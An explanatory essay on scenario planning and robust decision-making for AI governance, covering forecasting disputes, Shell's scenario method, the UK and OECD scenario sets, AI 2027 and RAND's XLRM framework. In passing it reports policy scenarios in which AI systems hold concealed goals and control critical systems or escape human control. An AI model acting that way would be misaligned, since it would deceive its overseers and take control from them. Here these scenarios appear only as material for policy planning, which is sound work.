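# Scenario planning and robust decision-making for AI governance

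## Planning for AI when neither its timing nor its nature is known

Scenario planning and robust decision-making are methods for choosing a policy when nobody can predict the future with much confidence. In scenario planning, people describe a few possible futures in detail and prepare for them. In robust decision-making, analysts test a policy against many possible futures, usually on a computer, to find those in which it fails. Planners have used these methods for wars, water supply and climate policy, and some researchers now want governments to use them for artificial intelligence (AI).

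A government could take one of three approaches to frontier AI developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. The first, waiting, leaves the law as it is until the evidence is clearer. The second, licensing now, imposes strict rules immediately, so that no company may train or release a system above a certain level of capability without a regulator's approval. The third, standby, pays now for testing capacity (staff, computers and legal access to unreleased systems) and creates standby powers, which the government can use only once an agreed measurement reaches a trigger, the value at which a prepared action starts.

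Governments can act on AI too early or too late. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report 2026. Early action may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. In a longer account published by the think tank RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the harms of acting late are vivid and easy to blame on someone, whereas the harms of acting early are spread widely. Compliance costs favour big companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the research that was never done. A government that compares only the harms it can see will therefore lean towards early action, whether or not early action is right.

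### When it might arrive

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, very often "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Sarma and colleagues use AGI to mean systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but other forecasters define it differently, and some don't define it.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), put three forecasts from 2026 next to each other. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicts AGI in 2027 and gives no definition. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 2028 for an "automated coder", a system that could do an AI laboratory's programming in place of its people. And the median expert on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs gives 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent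 of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. (The institute gives that median on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 at all.)

Individual estimates also change quickly. Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was predicting human-level AI in five to ten years in December 2025, but by October 2026 was predicting it for 2028 or 2029. He defines it as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for the news site Defense One, that some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027.

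Quite a lot of this spread comes from people using one word for several things. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, was 69 years later, in 2116. But definitions don't explain all of the spread, because Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. A government also can't safely rely on whichever forecasters have the best record because, as Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, most of them expected too little progress over the past 18 months.

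### What it might be like

Even if everyone agreed that AI would arrive in 2030, the government couldn't choose among its three options, because the choice depends just as much on how suddenly AI arrives, who holds it, how controllable it is and what it is good at.

Views differ on how suddenly AI will advance. One is that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then a lot, with each step having visible effects before the next. A second is that once AI does most of the research itself, years of progress could fit into months or weeks, and this could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. A third is that shortages of hardware, data or ideas will spread the same progress over a decade or more. Standby plans, which take effect when a trigger is met, suit the first and third cases fairly well. In the second, the trigger may go off too late or not at all, because the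 best evidence (how much of a company's research its own AI is doing) is in the company's private records.

Who holds the technology matters especially for licensing, because a regulator can supervise five companies much more easily than everyone with a copy of a capable model and some rented computers. A separate dispute concerns how quickly AI will spread through the economy. Those who expect rapid adoption point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, while those who expect slower adoption point to American factories, which took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector.

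A system that does most office work well could also pursue goals of its own, or it could not. If it doesn't, the more alarming worries about losing control of it would mostly not apply. Xavier points out that evidence on how well current safeguards work in practice is still limited, so a licensing regime might certify precautions that don't do much.

A better estimate of the date would also leave room for disagreement about when to regulate. Hassabis, whose own timeline is now very short, opposes writing rules before people understand the technology better, and says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Yet he has reportedly also warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raise their standards. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports both remarks. The two views are consistent, but someone with the same timeline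 and a greater fear of the incident could just as reasonably want the licence immediately.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. Risk is ignorance that we can quantify. An insurer doesn't know whose cars will be stolen next year, but it knows roughly how many, so it can multiply the probability of a theft by the loss and set a premium. Uncertainty in the broad sense covers any gap between what a decision-maker knows and what they need to know for the decision, whether or not anyone can quantify it.

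RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces in a system relate to one another, the probabilities of the important inputs, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and AI policy plausibly has all three. People disagree about whether licensing would make developers more careful or push them abroad (the model), whether AGI is two years away or twenty-four (the probabilities), and how much innovation is worth giving up for a given reduction in danger (the values).

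Some definitions of deep uncertainty are broader. The one in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* includes disagreement about the boundaries of the system, which for AI would cover whether a national regulator should model only domestic companies or foreign ones too. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty* adds that deep uncertainty comes from actions that people take over time as events unfold. For example, a licence granted in 2027 would change what developers do in 2028, and therefore the outcome being forecast.

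Many thoughtful people have put probabilities on how AI will develop, but the parties to the decision don't share them and have no agreed way of finding out whose are better. In climate policy, where the same argument is much older, some experts insist that refusing to give probabilities is worse than giving shaky ones, because ministers and journalists will then make up their own. That worry seems fair. Some inputs are also less uncertain than others. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as fairly robust signals, and predictions of a specific year as weak ones.

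### Two orders of work

Forecast-first planning goes in the order most people would expect. Analysts estimate how likely each future is, get agreement on the estimates, work out how each policy would do in each future, and recommend the one with the best average. If p(s) is the probability of future s, and u(a, s) is how good things are when the government picks policy a and s comes about, they recommend the policy with the largest

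EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the futures on the list and EU stands for expected utility.

Weighting outcomes by their probabilities works well when the probabilities are good, but any errors in them carry over into the average. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, most passenger forecasts left out low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response, and twenty years later the tunnel still hadn't carried the traffic its planners had counted on. Forecast-first planning also tends to shift the political argument from the policy to the forecast. A company that dislikes licensing can easily cast doubt on a forecast date such as 2028 without having to show that licensing is a bad idea. A forecast alone also often leaves out what the government most needs to know. As Sarma and colleagues remark, an official who learns that some event has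 a 20 per cent chance still knows little about whether a given policy would change that probability.

Decision-first planning starts with the candidate policies. Analysts build a large and varied set of futures, assess how each policy would perform in every one, identify the futures where it misses its goals, and look for what those futures have in common. Only then do they ask how likely those conditions are and whether changing the policy would remove the weakness. They are looking for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it is best in none.

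A toy example shows why the order can matter. Suppose licensing now costs the country c in delayed products and research whatever happens. Suppose it also prevents a harm of size h if dangerous systems turn up within five years, and otherwise does nothing. Licensing then beats waiting when p × h is greater than c, that is, when p, the probability of early arrival, is above c/h. If h is twenty times c, the threshold is 5 per cent. A minister who puts early arrival at 15 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 70 can go on disagreeing about timelines for as long as they like and still both vote for the licence. If h is only twice c, the threshold is 50 per cent and their quarrel about dates decides the vote. Starting from the policies tells the two of them which quarrel they are in. (They may of course disagree about c and h as well, or doubt that a licence would prevent the harm at all, which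 is why real analyses vary many inputs at once.)

We can do a rough version of this analysis for the government's three options without a computer. Waiting fails if a dangerous capability appears before a legislature can pass anything. Introducing licensing now fails if progress stalls and the country has paid for nothing, or if capable systems spread beyond the companies that hold licences. Standby fails if capabilities jump faster than the trigger process can respond, if developers can hide or game the measurement, or if the government of the day is unwilling to act. This comparison doesn't measure how much each option gains or loses in such futures, and the ranking can depend on how one scores those gains and losses.

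Decision-first planning has drawbacks. Planners still have to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and that judgment can amount to a forecast. The method also takes time and modelling skill. It tends to be worth the effort when uncertainty is deep, when there are many policies to choose from or combine, and when the system is too complicated for experts to predict a policy's results by intuition. A government with two options and reliable probabilities should calculate each option's expected value instead.

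### Both orders use scenarios

Both camps use scenarios extensively, although people sometimes mistakenly describe the debate as one between those who use them and those who don't. A scenario is a description of a possible future, with or without a probability attached.

The first difference is in how many futures each method considers. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030. As Xavier describes them, they range from a plateau through slowdown and continued progress to acceleration, and they have no probabilities attached because the evidence doesn't rule any of them out. The regional planning council for Sacramento, in California, tested its 2016 transport plan against 10,000 modelled futures, with different combinations of petrol prices, employment and driving habits. A reader can keep all the OECD scenarios in mind, but 10,000 futures are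 too many, so the analysts have to summarise them.

Scenario planning and decision-first work also arrive at their main scenarios at different stages. A scenario team usually picks its futures near the start by asking which forces matter most. In decision-first work, the scenarios people end up discussing emerge near the end, as descriptions of the conditions under which a particular policy failed.

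The last difference is in how planners use the scenarios. Defence planners often start with a scenario, such as a possible war, and derive forces, stocks and budgets from it. Sarma and colleagues want AI planners to do the same. They point out that governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to handle. Decision-first work starts with a plan and uses scenarios to find out where it fails. The distinction isn't sharp, since many scenario planners also check a finished plan against each of their four or five futures and prefer one that copes with them all. But a plan built to suit three futures has been checked against only those three, and its designers may not know how it would perform in a fourth.

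### Which decisions can wait

AI policy involves many decisions, and deep uncertainty affects some more than others. Three properties distinguish them fairly well: lead time (how long it takes to get from the decision to a working policy), reversibility (whether the government can undo it, and with what losses), and the harm from being wrong in each direction.

Whether a government can afford to wait before acting on a problem depends on two periods: the lead time, which is how long a response takes to put in place, and the warning time, which is the gap between the first clear sign of the problem and serious harm. If the lead time is shorter than the warning time, the government can wait for the sign and lose little. If it is longer, the government has to decide before the sign comes, on whatever evidence it has. A sudden arrival of AI shortens the warning time without changing the lead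 time.

| Decision | Lead time | Can the government undo it? | If it acts too early | If it acts too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing staff and access to unreleased systems | Long: hiring, agreements with developers | Yes, by cutting the budget | Some wasted money | It learns of dangers after release |
| Standby powers | Long: legislation | Mostly; unused powers can lapse | Legislative time, some risk of abuse | It improvises in a crisis |
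| Strict licensing | Long: a statute and a regulator | Partly; start-ups that gave up may not return | Less competition, lost research | Dangerous systems in use without safeguards |
| Allowing a company to publish a powerful model for anyone to copy | Almost none | No | Copies are beyond recall | A few companies keep the power |
| Research, training and computing infrastructure | Years | Partly; much of the money is gone | Idle capacity | Ground lost to other countries |
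| Help for displaced workers | Moderate | Yes | Some wasted money | Hardship until help arrives |

The entries are rough judgements that a specialist could dispute, but the rows call for different treatment. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar division by asking what evidence should trigger each policy. Labour policy can respond to effects once they appear in the economy, where W is probably long. Support for research should stay steady whatever one's timeline. Security measures should respond to a dangerous capability as soon as it exists, before anyone sells it, and should assume the shorter plausible timelines. Xavier applies one of the same tests inside government, proposing that officials classify each use of AI partly by whether its errors can be reversed. A tax demand that a citizen can appeal would then be in a different class from a wrongful detention.

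Testing capacity ranks well in this sorting because it is slow to build, easy to abandon and useful on most timelines. Standby and licensing also both need it. These are reasons to start building it now, but they don't justify building unlimited amounts. Sarma and colleagues warn that one can defend almost any precautionary spending by pointing to a large enough catastrophe, and money spent on remote dangers can't go to present ones.

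It is much harder to decide when to adopt strict licensing. It takes a long time to set up, which is a reason to decide early, but its mistakes are damaging and only partly reversible, so there is also a case for waiting. For licensing, the dispute about timelines does affect the choice. The shortest forecasts give it only limited support, because if AGI is one to four years away, as some leaders of AI companies believe, a licensing law that takes three years to pass and staff could come into force after the systems it was meant to govern have arrived.

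## How planning scenarios are built, from Shell to AI 2027

A planning scenario describes a future in enough detail for officials to derive requirements, budgets or response plans. If the scenario is that a foreign intelligence service steals the most capable American model in early 2027, a security official can work backwards to how well companies must guard their models, by what date and at what cost. "AI gets very powerful around 2030" is too vague to budget for. Many scenario writers choose the details in their scenarios with a procedure that developed in nuclear strategy and the oil business.

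### From a decision to four stories

Planners start with a decision and a future date at which to assess the options. For example, a government might be choosing between waiting, licensing frontier developers now and setting up standby powers, and want to know how each choice would look in 2030. The planners then list the driving forces, which are developments outside the government's control that could make an option work better or worse. For AI, these would include the supply of chips and electricity, how much research AI systems do themselves, rivalry between the United States and China, and the quality of models that anyone can download.

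The team then takes out what it can predict. Data centres already under construction will mostly open, and a new regulator will take years to staff, so both belong in every story. From the remaining forces the team picks the two that matter most to the decision and are hardest to predict, and treats each as an axis with two ends. Crossing the axes gives four boxes. With the speed of progress on one axis and the number of leading developers on the other, they might look like this:

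| | Few leading developers | Many leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | Tests give warning before serious harm. Standby powers work, and licensing can follow later. | Tests give warning, but a licence binds only some developers. Defences against misuse matter more. |
| Sudden progress | Standby powers may come into force too late. A licence already in place could help. | Standby comes too late and licences miss too many developers. The government falls back on emergency response. |

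The team then writes a story for each box that explains how the world got there from today, who did what, and why. Finally, it checks its options against each of the four stories by asking what the government would wish it had done five years earlier. In this example, testing capacity gives useful warning in the two boxes where progress is gradual. The case for early licensing is clear in only one box, where progress is sudden and few developers lead.

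Two axes are easy to draw and remember, but they leave out a lot. This grid, for example, omits whether AI systems stay under human control, which could matter more than either axis. The axes may also be correlated. If sudden progress comes from a company's AI doing research in private, that company will probably pull away from its rivals, and the team will struggle to write a believable story for the bottom right box.

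### Kahn at RAND and Wack at Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, gave the word "scenario" its meaning in planning. He described possible futures as if he were someone living in them, so he had to explain how one event led to the next. His most controversial scenarios suggested that a country could win a nuclear war. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and applied the technique to society at large.

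Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and wanted to apply it to oil. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes a first attempt from 1970 that used the grid above. The two large unknowns in France were how much natural gas would be available to compete with oil and whether the government would stop favouring national oil companies. Wack crossed them and got four scenarios. Writing each one out as fully as an ordinary Shell plan would have almost quadrupled the work, and the scenarios didn't help much with decisions. They only combined uncertainties that everybody had already noticed, and they suggested simple strategies that contradicted one another.

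Shell had the same problem with four scenarios for the whole company in 1971, which covered business as usual, much higher taxes on oil, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Its top managers were used to risking up to $50 million on whether there was oil under a patch of sea, but they could use geology to judge those risks. They had no way to judge the uncertainties in the scenarios. Wack came to regard scenarios like these as a first draft, useful for finding better questions.

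Wack added a much closer analysis of what could be predicted. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, anyone who knows the river can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad in three or four, and at Benares two days after that. Wack's team looked for developments in the oil market that had already happened but whose effects had yet to appear. They examined what each exporting country would do in its own interest. Iran would soon be pumping oil faster than anyone found new reserves there, so it would gain by charging more and perhaps pumping less. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but couldn't usefully spend the money from selling much more of it. No country had both ample reserves and a great need for cash, so none had a good reason to produce as much as the demand forecasts required. The team had at first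 treated a jump in prices as uncertain, but came to treat it as settled, with only its date and size still unknown.

In September 1972, Shell's planners showed the company's top managers a family of scenarios built around a supply crisis and a rival family in which energy stayed plentiful. They included the rival scenarios to discredit them. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required enormous new discoveries, producers willing to deplete their reserves to meet other countries' demand, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30 per cent in each oil province, but very low for all of them at once. (With just three provinces and independent outcomes, it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3 per cent.) Managers who expected to keep drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers as before could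 now see how much their plans depended on luck.

Even so, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the scenarios in the following months. Wack concluded that he had to change how managers pictured the world, and that a good document wasn't enough to do it. For 1973 he tailored the message to each group's main worry. Exploration managers heard that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners heard that their business was about to become a low-growth industry. The Arab oil embargo began that October.

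The team had tentatively dated the crisis to 1975, about two years off. The error was small compared with the timescale of Shell's investments, since a new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. A manager deciding on a refinery needed to know that demand would weaken during its lifetime, but not in which month. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, to estimate Shell's regret, or how much it would lose by having prepared for a crisis that hadn't come. Planners who expect AGI at a particular date could estimate their own regret the same way, using scenarios in which it arrives five and fifteen years later.

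Wack is not a neutral source, since he ran the planning unit and was describing its most famous success twelve years later. A 2013 account in Harvard Business Review credits both him and his colleague Edward Newland, and likewise describes prediction as never really the purpose.

### Sets of scenarios for AI

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows the Shell tradition quite closely but uses more axes. For the original 2023 edition, the Office's staff and more than 70 experts chose five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each had two extremes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded inconsistent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 edition still presents five scenarios, but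 it adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scores each of the six from one to five, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations.

Two of the five stories, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, share the lowest available capability score. In both, AI writes nearly all software by 2030 but still struggles with open-ended work. In Slow Burn, security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, freely available models come close to the best private ones, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Licensing a handful of companies would be easier in Slow Burn and would miss much of the danger in Open Frontier.

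Another pair of stories, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, does something similar for labour policy. In both, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, companies remove people from the work and large numbers lose their jobs. In the fifth story, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and it has concealed goals and significant control over critical systems.

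The office leaves British policy out of all five scenarios and doesn't estimate how likely each one is. If a scenario already included a licensing regime, officials couldn't use it to find out what licensing would change. A department can therefore test its plans against the scenarios, but it has to supply the plans, the costs and the definition of success itself. It should also watch for assumptions shared by all five. For instance, the office admits that its scenarios generally assume adoption rises with capability, though legal or cultural barriers could keep very capable systems out of use.

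The scenario narratives go out of date quickly. The office wrote the first edition in 2023, published it in 2025 and had rewritten every narrative by June 2026. The list of uncertainties changed only slightly, so a department that had planned around the list would have had less to redo than one that had planned around the narratives.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four broad OECD scenarios that differ only in how far AI advances. They are based on a review of the research, interviews with experts and the extension of past trends. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do various tasks that take a person hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help. If it slows, AI handles clearly defined tasks that take a person hours or days. If it continues, AI does many professional computer-based jobs that would take a person a month.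 If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own broad goals as circumstances change.

For each possibility they score nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and add variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". A labour ministry could compare these profiles with a list of occupations. It would need other sources on who owns the systems or how governments behave.

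The British and OECD teams also differ over how slow AI progress could be. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and couldn't rule out a plateau at about the level AI had reached by then. Eight months later, the Government Office for Science assumes systems substantially more capable than today's even at the bottom of its scale. That may well be the better reading of the evidence, but anyone who uses only the British scenarios won't test a policy against a stall, the future in which strict early licensing would look most wasteful.

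Other scenario sets focus on politics or economics. In 2025 RAND published eight scenarios that vary by how centralised AGI development is and by geopolitical outcome. Planners usually choose causes for their axes, but a geopolitical outcome is a result. The set is therefore better suited to starting from a bad outcome and asking what might have prevented it than to finding out what centralisation leads to.

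The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has held a scenario workshop on AI and national security. It has also published *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, which describes four futures for the G7 economies: flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and AGI. These scenarios raise questions for finance ministries about skilled immigration, private capital and support for smaller firms. A security planner could use the same four futures to ask who could cut off the country's access to the leading models.

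### One dated story: AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a single trajectory in dated instalments from mid-2025, then splits late on into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", which the OECD and British teams explicitly say they do not aim for.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They had no particular ending in mind and arrived at the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

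Five research supplements support the story in AI 2027, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI improves once it helps to do AI research), the goals AI systems might have, and security. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 relied heavily on extending straight lines through past growth in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For later years, it models a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and it measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using its own AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without it. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by roughly a quarter, and a multiplier of 3 would about double it. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain reaches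 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

They give a more extreme example to show how smooth trends could produce a sudden arrival. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year, and AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost would halve every 3.65 days until researchers ran out of improvements to find. If ordinary research would have reached that limit in another five to ten years, accelerated research would reach it in about 18 to 37 days.

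AI 2027 acknowledges that this part is much shakier. In its scenario, AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027. It says this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, so the change could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. 2027 was the year it considered most likely for AGI (the mode). The date by which it considered AGI as likely as not to have arrived (the median) was somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode if a forecast gives some weight to a long run of later dates.

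AI 2027 also drew on war games. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players, which the group has run more than 30 times with participants including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point that feels anywhere near predictable, as major governments will be weighing extreme moves afterwards. Most games end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war.

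A planner can learn from these games what people tend to do in that position, but not how likely the position is. The breakthrough and the theft have already happened in all thirty games, so the games are not independent samples of the future.

AI 2027 can give a security planner deadlines that the other scenario sets don't. In the scenario, OpenBrain is far from able to keep out a determined foreign state in early 2026, and China has its model by April 2027. If proper security took two years to install, anyone who believed the scenario would have had to start installing it in April 2025, the month AI 2027 was published.

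### What the detail is good for

Writing out a whole scenario makes people work out details that a summary can omit. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander lists opinions he changed while working on the scenario. One is that people will be frightened by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, so cyberwarfare will be among the first AI skills to matter between countries. A planning team that had only listed "misuse" as a driving force could have missed the order in which these threats would arrive, which affects which defences to fund first.

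A detailed scenario also lets people rehearse. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, mostly warns about scenarios but praises Dark Winter, a 2001 American exercise about a smallpox attack. The exercise revealed that officials had few responses available, that hospitals had no room for a surge of patients, and that state and federal authorities would get in each other's way. These weaknesses would matter in many other epidemics, so people could learn from them even if they thought a smallpox attack unlikely.

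People also remember stories. Shell's planners drew the coming crisis as a stretch of rapids on a river, and Wack reports that company managers from Finland to New Zealand knew what "the rapids" meant. They could therefore make their own decisions in their own markets and still be roughly consistent with each other. But people remember the story better than the reasoning. Alexander thinks the supplements turn AI 2027 "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution", and he says a lot of people didn't notice they existed.

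### How likely is a ten-step story?

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, and nearly always makes it less so. If a story consists of steps A₁ to Aₙ, the probability that all of them happen is

P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given that". Take a story with ten steps, each of them 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones. Each step is a good bet, yet the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. For the whole to be as likely as not, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely.

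Some details deserve a probability below 80 per cent. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland recalls that the authors gave the exact goal of the AI in their story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and he accepts that anything so specific will be unlikely on its own. Adding one equally unlikely detail to the ten-step story would lower its probability to 1 or 2 per cent.

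Montgomery and Nelson describe the conjunction fallacy, in which people often judge a story with more conditions to be more likely than one with fewer, provided the events fit together and match their existing beliefs. A scenario writer who adds motives, names and dates therefore makes the story more convincing, even though it becomes less probable.

Critics of scenarios can also get this arithmetic wrong. If they multiply the standalone probabilities of the steps, their figure will be too low whenever one step helps to bring about the next. For example, if two events each have a 50 per cent chance, but the second follows the first nine times out of ten, the chance of both is 45 per cent, not 25. The product also covers only one exact path. Many other paths could lead to an equally dangerous system at about the same time, and the minister has to worry about all of them together. The chance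 of such a system could be 70 per cent even if the chance of one particular story is only 11 per cent.

The AI Futures Project argues that such a story can be valuable even though nobody could get it all right. The group calls predicting superhuman AI in 2027 an "impossible task" and compares its work to the American military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan.

How well this defence works depends largely on how many of the steps must happen for a given preparation to help. Suppose the preparation costs c and prevents a harm of size h if those steps happen. If only the first two of the ten must happen, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and the preparation is worthwhile when h is more than about 1.6 times c. Protecting models from theft is probably like this, since it helps whichever company is ahead and whatever goals its AI turns out to have. If all ten steps must happen, as they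 would for a law written around the particular company, rival and month in the story, h has to be more than nine times c.

The defence also assumes that preparing for an unlikely future does no harm in the likelier ones. Montgomery and Nelson give a Cold War counterexample, taken from the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although one was highly unlikely. Planning for such an attack encouraged governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert and to organise decisions around speed, which raised the chance of an accidental launch. An AI equivalent would be a government that read the race ending, sped up its own programme to avoid losing, and so helped to start the race. AI 2027 stresses that its story isn't a recommendation, but a frightened reader could still respond this way.

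### Anchors and frightening stories

Montgomery and Nelson don't want governments to give up scenarios, because they think relying on probabilities alone has failed as well. American aviation and security agencies had warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because the plot seemed so unlikely. People tend to treat small probabilities as zero. A scenario can prevent this, but may then lead people to overestimate them.

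The authors warn about anchoring, the tendency for a first estimate to keep later ones close to it. The danger is greatest when planners have only one scenario, but it remains when they have several, because people often settle on a favourite. Officials who commission a study of one future may also come to think it more likely simply because somebody has studied it. The year in AI 2027's title is itself an anchor. In November 2025 its authors added a note, "to prevent misunderstandings", that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built. They also offer $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, which is a sensible precaution if planners read the alternatives.

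Another warning is that people who have a terrible outcome vividly in mind tend to respond to how bad it is and stop asking how likely it is, which psychologists call probability neglect. Montgomery and Nelson's gravest example is the American "one percent doctrine", under which officials had to treat a 1 per cent chance of a threat as a certainty. This makes the expected benefit of acting look a hundred times larger than it is, and Montgomery and Nelson blame the doctrine for hypervigilance about Iraq's weapons programmes. They also recount that President Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. The novel was a poor reason to spend more, though the extra spending could still have been wise.

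Most of this evidence comes from general research on judgement and from stories about presidents, so we can't tell from it how far an AI scenario would distort a real budget. But the mechanisms are plausible enough to guard against. Montgomery and Nelson advise governments to commission a varied set of scenarios, include some commonplace ones, and use writers who know the technology. They also want writers to change the present only as much as the story requires. They would rule out stories that depend on machine-learning methods that don't yet exist, or on an imminent "singularity", their example of a heroic assumption about technology.

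That last rule is hard to accept for AI. Applied strictly in 2020, it could have excluded a scenario in which AI systems would, within six years, pass professional exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple instructions. The Government Office for Science now reports that AI systems can do both. Wack complained that forecasters usually assume tomorrow's world will be much like today's, which works well until a forecast matters most. A rule of minimal change would build the same assumption into scenarios.

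Wack kept the disturbing scenarios and added a surprise-free one, in which managers could recognise their own expectations. He thought every set needed such a scenario, even though it rarely comes true. A government using AI 2027 could pair it with the OECD's plateau scenario, or with a version in which the same events happen five years later, and test each proposal against both. Some proposals will make sense only in the more frightening scenario, and ministers ought to know which ones before they approve funding.

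## How Robust Decision Making tests a policy against many futures

A government that checks a proposal against AI 2027 and a plateau scenario learns how the proposal would do in two futures. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed from the 1990s onwards, uses a computer to test a proposal against hundreds or thousands of futures.

The method grew out of an argument over combat simulations, which RAND was working on heavily in the early 1980s. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set out on a two-month voyage to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war before it started. The modellers refused, saying that their simulations were meant to give "insight". The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody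 could trust.

Lempert thinks the sceptics should instead have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them. For example, Britain lost a ship to an anti-ship missile attack that worked much better than expected. A modeller couldn't have known that in advance, but could have simulated the campaign with both poor and good missiles to see which plans depended on the missiles being poor.

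This is exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a model many times under different assumptions to learn what follows from each, without treating any single run as a prediction. In 1993 Steven Bankes, also at RAND, contrasted it with "consolidative" modelling, which combines known facts into a model that can substitute for the real system once validated. Engineers have such models for bridges, but nobody has one for AI policy, so analysts there can use only exploratory models or none at all.

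### Setting up the problem

RDM starts with the people who have a stake in the decision. Together with the analysts, they fill in four lists, which RAND labels XLRM:

- X, the uncertainties: things outside the government's control that could change how a policy turns out.
- L, the levers: the policies it could adopt.
- R, the relationships: how the levers and uncertainties produce results, usually in the form of a computer model.
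- M, the measures: what counts as success.

For the government choosing between waiting, licensing and standby, X might include the pace of AI progress, the time between the first warning sign and serious harm, and the number of developers operating abroad. L would contain the three options and their settings, such as the test score that triggers the standby powers. M might be the number of months a dangerous system is in use without safeguards, and the cost of delays in bringing products to market. R would be the equations that connect these.

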